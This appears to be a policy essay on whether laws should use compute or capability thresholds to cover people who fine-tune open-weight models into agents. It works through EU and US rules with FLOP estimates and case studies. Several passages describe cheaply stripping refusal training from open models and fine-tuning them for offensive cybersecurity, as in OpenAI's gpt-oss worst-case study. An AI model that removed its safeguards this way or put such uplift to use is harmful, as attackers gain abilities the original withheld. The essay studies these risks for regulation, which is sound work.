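# Capability and compute triggers for regulating people who fine-tune open models into agents

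## Who fine-tunes open models, and what a legal trigger does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral release models in this form, and other people then train them further for their own purposes, sometimes so that the model can carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step. Laws on advanced AI mostly address the company that trained the original model. When they also cover people who modify it, they usually rely on a compute trigger, which imposes a legal duty once the further training has used more than a set amount of computing power. A capability trigger instead imposes the duty when the modified model can do specified things, such as work unaided for hours or find and exploit software flaws.

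### One training run, from download to agent

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen of Surge AI, a company with its own collections of training tasks, described a modification of this kind in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026). They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released with open weights. They trained it on 1,700 software tasks, and it became markedly better at finishing such tasks on its own.

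The weights they downloaded are the numbers the model uses to compute each next piece of text. Kimi K2.7 Code has about a trillion of them and uses some 32 billion at each step. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, without an account that the original developer could suspend. They may still not know how the weights were produced. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

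Fine-tuning means training a model further after its developer has stopped. The training software adjusts the weights in many small steps to make preferred outputs more likely, and the model keeps most of what it learned before. The Surge team left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside them. For a table of weights W, the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the modified model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of the size the team chose (32 columns in B, 32 rows in A) holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

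What the adapter learns depends on the training method. In a simple method, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it, the model instead acts in an environment, often a real or simulated software project, and learns from the results. The Surge run repeated this cycle many times.

It began with a task. In 1,000 of the 1,700 cases this was a real software project, frozen at one version, with a written request for a change. The other 700 put the model in a working computer environment and asked for some finished product. The model then made eight attempts at each task, reading files, running commands and writing code inside a sealed-off environment. One such attempt is a rollout. When a rollout ended, automatic checks that the model had never seen graded the result, and the grade became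 the reward:

R = (share of requested checks passed), or 0 if any test of existing behaviour fails.

A rollout that met 3 of 12 requested checks earned 0.25. A rollout that met all 12 but broke something that used to work earned 0. Finally, the software compared each reward with the average for the eight attempts, divided the difference by the spread of the eight rewards, and adjusted the adapter to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Partial credit matters because the model learns nothing when all eight rewards are equal. If a model fully solves a task one time in ten, and only full solutions count, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail.

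The team ran 108 rounds of training, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task, for a total of 13,824 rollouts. No person demonstrated a solution during the training. The same procedure can train skills other than repairing software if it is given different tasks and checks.

Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks the team tried. The share of tasks solved rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing programs, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. SWE-Marathon asks for complete systems, some of which experts think would take a person up to 400 hours. The original model finished one of its 20 tasks, and the modified model, called the derivative, finished five. Four more tasks are weak evidence alone, but the improvement pooled across the separate sets of tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Nothing in the training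 resembled those long builds. This matters for regulation because it shows that a modifier cannot tell from the training tasks alone what else the model has become better at.

All this took 64 Nvidia H200 chips and freely available software. Regulators measure the computing used in such a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of work, not a chip's speed, which is given in operations per second. An H200 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so 64 of them could perform about 5.5 × 10^21 in a day. Mehta and colleagues give no running time. Even a month at top speed, which real runs do not reach, would come to less than a fiftieth of the 10^25 FLOP or more that developers of the largest models use for one training run.

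### Who the modifiers are

Surge AI is a business with access to expensive chips, but many people who modify open models have far fewer resources. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main hub for publishing and downloading models, counted 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 39% of downloads that year, up from 17% before 2022. Much of their work is modest, such as compressing a model to fit on a smaller machine, adapting it to a narrow use, or repackaging it. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

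The number of derivatives is therefore a poor guide to how many people are training autonomous agents, and sources also count derivatives differently. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba puts the total at more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter filter. It excludes mere repackaging and anything with five downloads or fewer, and relies on a label that names the parent model. By this measure, Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives by February 2026, and Chinese models together accounted for 70%. A European or American rule that relied on the original developer's cooperation would therefore depend mostly on companies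 in China.

Firms and research groups are the most serious fine-tuners of open models. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese open model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Academic work makes fine-tuning easier for others. *SWE-Master* (2026) provides a complete recipe, including code, for turning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into a software agent that resolves 61.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. Developers with large budgets can work at a larger scale. Alibaba's team ran 20,000 practice environments in parallel for Qwen3-Coder, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

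Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been modified at least twice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that modified models tended to have shorter descriptions than the models they were built from, and that these descriptions more often consisted of templates or automatically generated text.

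The legal literature distinguishes the upstream developer, who trained and released the original model, from downstream modifiers, meaning anyone else who changes it, chiefly by training it further. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define the second group more broadly to include people who build software around the model without changing its weights. They prefer to regulate upstream developers first. This is workable for closed models, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can vet customers, monitor what they train on and cut off their access. It can do none of this once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues concede that many upstream duties are impractical for open models, which is the main reason to consider duties for modifiers.

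### The trigger and the duty

A rule for modifiers has two parts. The trigger is the condition that brings someone under the law, and the duty is what that person must then do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately. It calls thresholds, whether in FLOP or in number of users, "imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding whom a policy covers. It advises lawmakers to state the policy's purpose first, choose a threshold to fit it, and leave room to change the unit of measurement as well as the number. For instance, the European Commission's guidance sets the threshold for modifiers at one third of the original model's training compute, but another regulator could attach the same duties to a test score.

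Williams and colleagues list the kinds of duty a trigger could impose. The lightest is registration, which requires the modifier to tell an authority which model it has changed, how, and for what purpose. Documentation is more demanding, though updating the original developer's technical description would be enough. Both duties would help regulators understand a group they know little about.

The heavier duties are expensive. A testing duty would require the modifier to check the derivative for dangerous abilities or produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. A safeguards duty would require new protections where the modification had altered the old ones. The list also includes internal policies, for example on copyright.

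The remaining duty, incident reporting, applies after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the law must specify which events count, what a report contains, who has to file it and who receives it. Deciding who has to file is awkward for open-weight derivatives, because someone who publishes a model for download may never learn what strangers do with their copies.

Timing also limits which triggers can be paired with which duties. A modifier can estimate compute before training starts, so a compute trigger can support a duty to register in advance. A capability trigger cannot, because nobody can establish what a derivative can do until it exists. Finding out whether a capability trigger applies also requires testing the model, which is nearly the same as one of the duties the trigger would likely impose. Some of the cost of that first test therefore falls on people who turn out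 to have no duties under the law.

### Two ways to raise risk

A modifier can make a model more dangerous by making it more capable. The Surge run is a benign example of added capability, but training a model to find software flaws for defenders would be more worrying because attackers can use the same skill.

The other way is to weaken the safeguards. Upstream developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier can undo that training. The model then answers requests it used to refuse, though it has gained no new knowledge. Williams and colleagues cite research in which removing the safeguards cost little and left the model's abilities largely intact. Training a model on harmless material can also weaken its refusals by accident, without anyone noticing.

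A single trigger can easily catch added ability and miss weakened safeguards, or the reverse. A compute trigger set high enough to spare hobbyists will miss weakened safeguards almost entirely, because weakening them takes so little compute. It will also miss added ability wherever a small training run is enough to produce it. A capability trigger is better at catching added ability, but whether it catches weakened safeguards depends on what the test compares. If examiners get past the original model's refusals to measure the most it can do, the original and the derivative will score alike. A rule that looks for a higher score will then miss the change, even though an ordinary user can now get answers that the original would have withheld. A trigger based only on whether the modifier altered the safeguards would miss added ability. Nothing in the Surge team's account suggests that it altered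 them, and its model would go unexamined however capable it became.

### Four tests of a good trigger

Williams and colleagues say that any criterion for deciding which modifiers the law covers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game, and not overly inclusive.

The size of the modifier's business shows why the first of these is needed, since anyone can look up revenue or headcount but neither indicates much about what the model can do. Compute is a better proxy for original models than for modifications. Larger original models are generally more capable, while modifications build on the work the original developer has already done. They judge that improvement in capability is likely to be a good proxy for some risks. They are right to say only "some", because such a trigger can miss risks when only the safeguards have changed.

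Compute is easier to measure than capability, though modifiers may not always be able to work out how much they used. Measuring capability requires evaluating the finished model. Many developers already run general benchmarks, which helps, but scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. The unmodified Kimi K2.7 Code scored 31.0% on the public DeepSWE leaderboard and 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it with the same surrounding software. That gap is more than a third of the gain they report from training. If a threshold fell between the two scores, whether the model met it would depend on who ran the test.

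Modifiers can game each trigger in a different way. Under a compute trigger, a modifier can stop training just below the limit or restructure the run to use less compute. Under a capability trigger, the model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A modifier that tests its own model and benefits from a low score has an incentive not to try hard.

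The requirement that a trigger not be overly inclusive matters most for small actors. A trigger that applied to anyone who has fine-tuned a model would be easy to check and hard to evade, but it would cover thousands of students and hobbyists, most of whom have made nothing more dangerous than the model they downloaded. A higher threshold would spare them but miss inexpensive changes that do add risk. Williams and colleagues address this tradeoff with a staged test that combines several criteria, which they would introduce only if harm from modified models continued despite voluntary guidance and upstream rules.

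## How compute triggers treat fine-tuners

The European Union set its compute threshold so high that almost no one who fine-tunes a model meets it. The threshold appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

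### The one-third rule

The Act puts its duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and the developer's duties continue. The Act recognises that other people can fine-tune a model into a new one but does not specify when this makes them providers.

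The Commission's starting principle is that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Similarly, under EU product law, a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, purpose or type.

On its own, this principle would be a capability trigger, and modifiers would have to test their models to find out whether it applied. The Commission makes it a compute trigger by adding an "indicative criterion" that the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. It expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to involve a large amount of new data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the most capable class under the Act, the Commission also expects the modification to create risks that the original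 developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It cites no experiments to support the one-third threshold.

The rule uses a fraction because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A modifier usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out of the comparison. In effect, the rule applies when the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model originally trained on 36 trillion tokens, the threshold is 12 trillion.

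The Commission wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have made it harder to modify large models without taking on legal duties. But the threshold rises with the size of the original model, and larger models are generally more capable. Modifiers can therefore use the most compute without taking on duties when they work on the models that could do the most harm.

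Some modifiers will not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

- For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all, a figure that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still reported a year later.

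These fallbacks are nearly always stricter than the real calculation. An ordinary model may have taken anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third of its actual compute can be up to 100 times the fallback. The fallback for the more dangerous class of models is looser, at 100 times the one for ordinary models. At top speed, the 64 chips that Surge AI used to train its agent could pass the lower fallback in about six days and the higher one in about 600 days.

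A modifier who meets the compute threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the heavier duties, because the Commission presumes that the derivative is also a systemic-risk model. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The modifier can argue, using benchmark results for example, that the derivative is not among the most advanced models, but bears the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. Safeguards don't count at this stage, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model falls outside the class.

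The duties for other general-purpose models are lighter and cover only the modification, for example by requiring a description of the changes and the new training data.

Few people will face either set of duties soon. The European Commission concedes that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It also says, in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A small training run that greatly increased a model's capabilities would be a significant change, and the Commission could in theory call the modifier a provider because the one-third figure is only indicative. But a modifier who relied on the published answers would have good reason to expect otherwise.

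Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the compute threshold. It takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes made by others. That arrangement is weak for open-weight models, whose developers often don't know who has modified them.

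Another gap affects models just under the systemic-risk line of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 10^24. The Commission includes the compute behind the starting weights when it assesses systemic risk, so the derivative's total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the line. But the modifier added only about a tenth of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative criterion. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

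### What goes into the count

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate compute. One works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations one chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum the run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

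The other method works from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and four are in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, therefore used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

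This shortcut suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that Surge modified, uses only some of its trillion parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute about thirtyfold. Modifiers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must record their assumptions.

The Commission has two definitions of training compute, which differ in the operations they count. For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For systemic-risk models, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative total, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

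The distinction matters for agentic fine-tuning because of rollouts, which the guidelines never mention. In a typical run, the model first generates rollouts, its attempts at the task, with its weights fixed. The software then passes the recorded attempts through the model again, forward and backward, to calculate the update. On a narrow reading, only this later stage contributes directly to parameter updates, so modifiers of ordinary models can leave out the compute used to generate rollouts. The update does depend on the rollouts, but if "directly" covered everything an update depends on, the Commission would hardly have needed the broader definition.

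Under the cumulative definition, the compute used to generate rollouts almost certainly counts. The Commission says that developers who train on privately generated data must include the compute used to generate it, even for data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts are likewise data that a model generates for its own training, and developers discard many of them.

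If the software trains once on every rollout, counting generation as well as training raises the total by only a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. If it trains on one rollout in ten, the total more than quadruples. For ten rollouts of equal length, the narrow definition, which leaves out generation, then gives 6 units of work, while the cumulative definition, which includes it, gives 26.

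Even the cumulative count lets developers leave out the compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, for training separate models that score the attempts, and for failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data is hard to tell apart from other public data. A modifier who published its rollouts could therefore argue that the compute used to generate them no longer counted.

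### One agent, two answers

One well-documented training run shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the training of DeepSWE-Preview, a programming agent unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. Together AI, a cloud company, and a team called Agentica trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks, using 64 H100 chips for six days. The model's first-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

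The original model's compute is easy to estimate. Qwen3-32B is dense and has 32.8 billion parameters, according to the description of *SA-SWE-32B*, another agent built from it. Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-32B's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act does not presume that it is a systemic-risk model. A third of that compute is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

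Six days is 518,400 seconds. Together AI does not report utilisation, but with the 50% that the Commission assumes in its examples, the run comes to:

64 × 518,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The run used 0.7% of the compute needed to make the team a provider. To reach the threshold, the team would have had to keep the same chips busy for more than two years. Under the fallback, the same run used about half the compute needed and would reach the threshold after 12 days. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 70, though the model, the training and the risk are identical. Which one applies depends on whether the modifier can work out how much compute Alibaba used. Alibaba has published the necessary figures, so the higher threshold applies. If it had kept them secret, the lower one might apply, so an upstream developer can create legal duties for people downstream by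 not publishing its figures.

The 50% assumption is also too high for reinforcement learning. The team ran 200 rounds of training with 512 rollouts each, or 102,400 rollouts. Suppose every rollout was 64,000 tokens long, the limit the team set when it later tested the model. By the 6 · P · D formula, training on all of them once would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the hardware estimate. Generating them would add only about a third to that. Chips generate text inefficiently, and in this kind of training they may also sit idle while software tests run. A modifier who used the Commission's 50% could be off by far more than the permitted 30%.

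Some of the team's training runs would not count at all. The team tried the same kind of training on versions of Qwen3-32B that had first learned from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, and saw no improvement after 100 rounds. Those runs appear to have helped only by showing the team what to avoid. During the main run, the software also ignored any rollout that ran out of time, steps or room for text. These rollouts add nothing to the narrow count, but the cumulative count would include the compute used to generate them.

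No version of the count includes computing done after training. When DeepSWE-Preview made 16 attempts at each problem and a separate system chose among them, its score rose from 42% to 59%, a gain almost as large as the one from training.

### American thresholds

State laws in the United States set higher compute thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was unusual in having a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have counted as a developer under the bill if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That is close to a third of the bill's main threshold, but it did not rise with the size of the original model.

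SB 1047 was clearer than the EU guidelines about fine-tuning below that line. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model's derivatives from causing severe harm. Supporters of open-weight models objected strongly, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with published weights. Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

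California's current law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers are only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model, so someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute is not covered. The law's most demanding duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

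New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered some models made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

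The table compares the DeepSWE run, at 50% utilisation, with each threshold. The California and New York figures show only scale, because the run would not meet those rules' other conditions.

| Threshold | FLOP | DeepSWE run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 49% |
| EU, one third of Qwen3-32B's compute | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.7% |
| EU fallback, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.5% |
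| SB 1047, fine-tuning (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 0.05% |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 | 0.02% |

The run also fell far below SB 1047's $10 million cost threshold. It used 9,216 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

### Why regulators still count compute

A compute trigger's main advantage is that it can apply before training starts. Developers must reserve chips and set a budget before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute in advance. A developer who foresees crossing the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission before training ends. This gives a regulator time to ask questions while the developer can still change its plans. That time is especially valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have downloaded them.

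The calculation is also easy enough that a student can work out an upper limit in a few minutes from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the manufacturer's specifications. The Commission says it wanted conditions that are simple to check because so many people have to find out whether the law covers them. Most will learn that it does not, and a compute trigger lets them learn this with little effort.

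Outsiders can sometimes tell that a run stayed below a compute threshold without knowing its utilisation, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. At 100%, which real runs don't reach, the DeepSWE run would have used 3.28 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly below the lower EU fallback of 3.33 × 10^22. Anyone who trusts the reported chips and duration can therefore rule out a breach without examining the model. A regulator who doubts those figures can compare them with the records of the company that rented out the chips, though this is harder when modifiers own their hardware.

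Nor can a modifier lower the count, as it could a capability score, by testing the model half-heartedly.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. A compute threshold is easier to justify as a first screen, with regulators using other evidence to decide what happens next. EU law already works partly this way for systemic-risk models, since developers above the threshold can contest their status with capability evidence and the Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Even as a first screen, compute works less well for modifications than for original models.

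### Closing the loopholes

Splitting a training run is the most obvious way around the one-third rule. The guidelines do not define "the original model" for cases where several people modify a model in succession. If each person compares their work with the version they downloaded, three people could each add just under a third of that version's compute. The total would grow by a factor of almost 4/3 each time, reaching nearly 2.4 times the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

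The remedy is to add up all the modifications since the original release. The Commission's cumulative count already does something similar by including the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses or merges. SB 53 also counts successive stages of training together if the same developer carries them out. Extending this to a chain of unrelated developers would require records of who modified what and how much compute they used, but model hubs have only patchy records. It could also be unfair, because the last person in the chain could incur duties for a small change after others had used most of the compute.

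Compute triggers are harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. This can transfer some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute used to train it. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Counting all of it would be excessive, since anyone who trained on a few thousand outputs from a leading model would appear to have used 10^25 FLOP or more.

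New York's legislators tried another solution in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. This targets distillation directly and exempts small projects. But it would miss a developer who distilled a model for less than that, and regulators might struggle to prove where the training data came from.

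These repairs target people who hide or split up large amounts of compute. They would not catch the DeepSWE team, which trained its agent in a single run and published the details. A regulator could cover that run only by lowering the threshold to around 10^22 FLOP, which would also cover any harmless project that ran 64 such chips continuously for four days.

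## How much capability a small training run can add

Regulating cheap training runs makes sense only if those runs can add dangerous capability. Experiments since 2025 show that training a weak model on a small budget can greatly raise its cybersecurity scores. But the trained models have rarely beaten the best open-weight model already available, so an attacker would usually do better to download a stronger model than to train a weaker one.

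### A well-funded attempt that added little

In August 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. To estimate the worst that could follow, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's own reinforcement learning software to fine-tune the model to score as high as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

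They do not report how much compute they used. At $3 a chip-hour and 50% utilisation, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 18 times the lower of the EU's fallback thresholds, so this was a test of what a rich attacker could do.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general science questions. Its biology scores rose substantially, but most of that improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it on that task.

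The team compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly equalled o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing.

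In cybersecurity, the training added almost no capability. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help.

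Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, since another open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisory group agreed that the fine-tuned versions fell short of High in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in these conclusions. However, the team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated what they could do and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, an error that would run against OpenAI's interest. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level even if no single release appeared to matter.

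The cybersecurity result is probably out of date. Most of the model's failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which have little to do with security. Agentic fine-tuning is meant to fix these problems, and Surge AI's run in 2026 suggests that it can. OpenAI's security training set was also small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

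### Large gains on small budgets

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested ways to improve an agent with a budget of eight Nvidia H100 chip-hours, worth less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model, and was tested on 36 challenges from a competition for high school students. Before any changes, it solved an average of 58% of them on the first attempt. The best method raised that rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%, or about eight more challenges.

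That method involved no training. The agent revised its instructions after each failure and tried again. The comparison also favours this method, because it was allowed several attempts to succeed while the alternative was allowed only one.

Training helped, but less. After fine-tuning on 33 of its own successful runs, the model did consistently better than the original on challenges it had not trained on. Collecting the runs, training and testing together took 7.1 chip-hours. Even at the chips' top speed, that is 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower EU fallback. A compute threshold low enough to cover this run would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. But the challenges were easy, and Wei and colleagues compared the agent with its unmodified self, not with the leading models of the time.

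In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains on a harder test. Their independent team of seven fine-tuned three open Qwen models for cybersecurity and ran them on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that each require the model to reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software.

| Starting model | Parameters (used per token) | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
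| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion (10 billion) | 29.1% | 50.1% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (27 billion) | 54.5% | 63.2% | 8.7 |

The team gives no figure for cost or compute, but the size of its training set allows a rough upper estimate. It trained each model three times over on 164,269 recorded runs, none longer than 262,144 tokens. If every run had been that long, each model would have processed about 1.3 × 10^11 tokens. For the model with the largest gain, the 6 · P · D formula then gives:

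6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP

The estimated training compute is 7% of the lower EU fallback threshold. The formula leaves out the extra computation that very long texts require, but the estimate would have to be about 14 times too low for the training run to reach the threshold. The formula also leaves out the compute that stronger models used to produce the recorded runs, which the Commission would include in its cumulative count. Li and colleagues say producing and filtering such data can cost more than the training.

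This is the best evidence in favour of a capability trigger. Seven people increased a model's success rate fivefold in a skill that attackers want, using a training run that a compute trigger would probably have missed. The low starting score of 9.8% may exaggerate the gain. Before training, the same model solved 33% of the capture-the-flag challenges the team tried, so it already had more security skill than the starting score suggests. Some of the training may have taught it to apply that skill to a long task. That distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because the original model would have failed at the task and the derivative succeeds.

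### What more attempts can buy

Wei and colleagues' result suggests that people may be able to get much of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the model, which would be awkward for any rule about fine-tuning. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how often agents solved Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag challenges, at different spending limits. Success rose steadily with the amount spent on running the model. DeepSWE-Preview similarly improved with extra attempts. Spending more on running a model doesn't create a new derivative, so there is no modifier for the law to regulate.

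Repeated attempts work best when an attacker can start again from the same position, for example when examining a copy of a program on a private machine. A live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore measured single-attempt success separately. To raise it, an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, by training it or reorganising how it works. An attacker must also repeat the extra attempts for each new target, whereas a skill gained through training stays in the weights and is available to anyone who obtains a copy.

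Harder tasks also need many more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts in private but would hesitate to do so on a live system, where they would attract attention.

In results from the Chinese company Z.ai, further training improved performance more than extra time did. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of developing working exploits, when given two hours for each task, and 39 when given six. GLM-5.3, its successor with further training, solved 105 with two hours for each.

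### GLM-5.3's gains, and their unknown cost

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, the network produced by the first and usually largest stage of training. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The table gives Z.ai's own figures, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of the strongest closed models at the time.

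| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, turning flaws into exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
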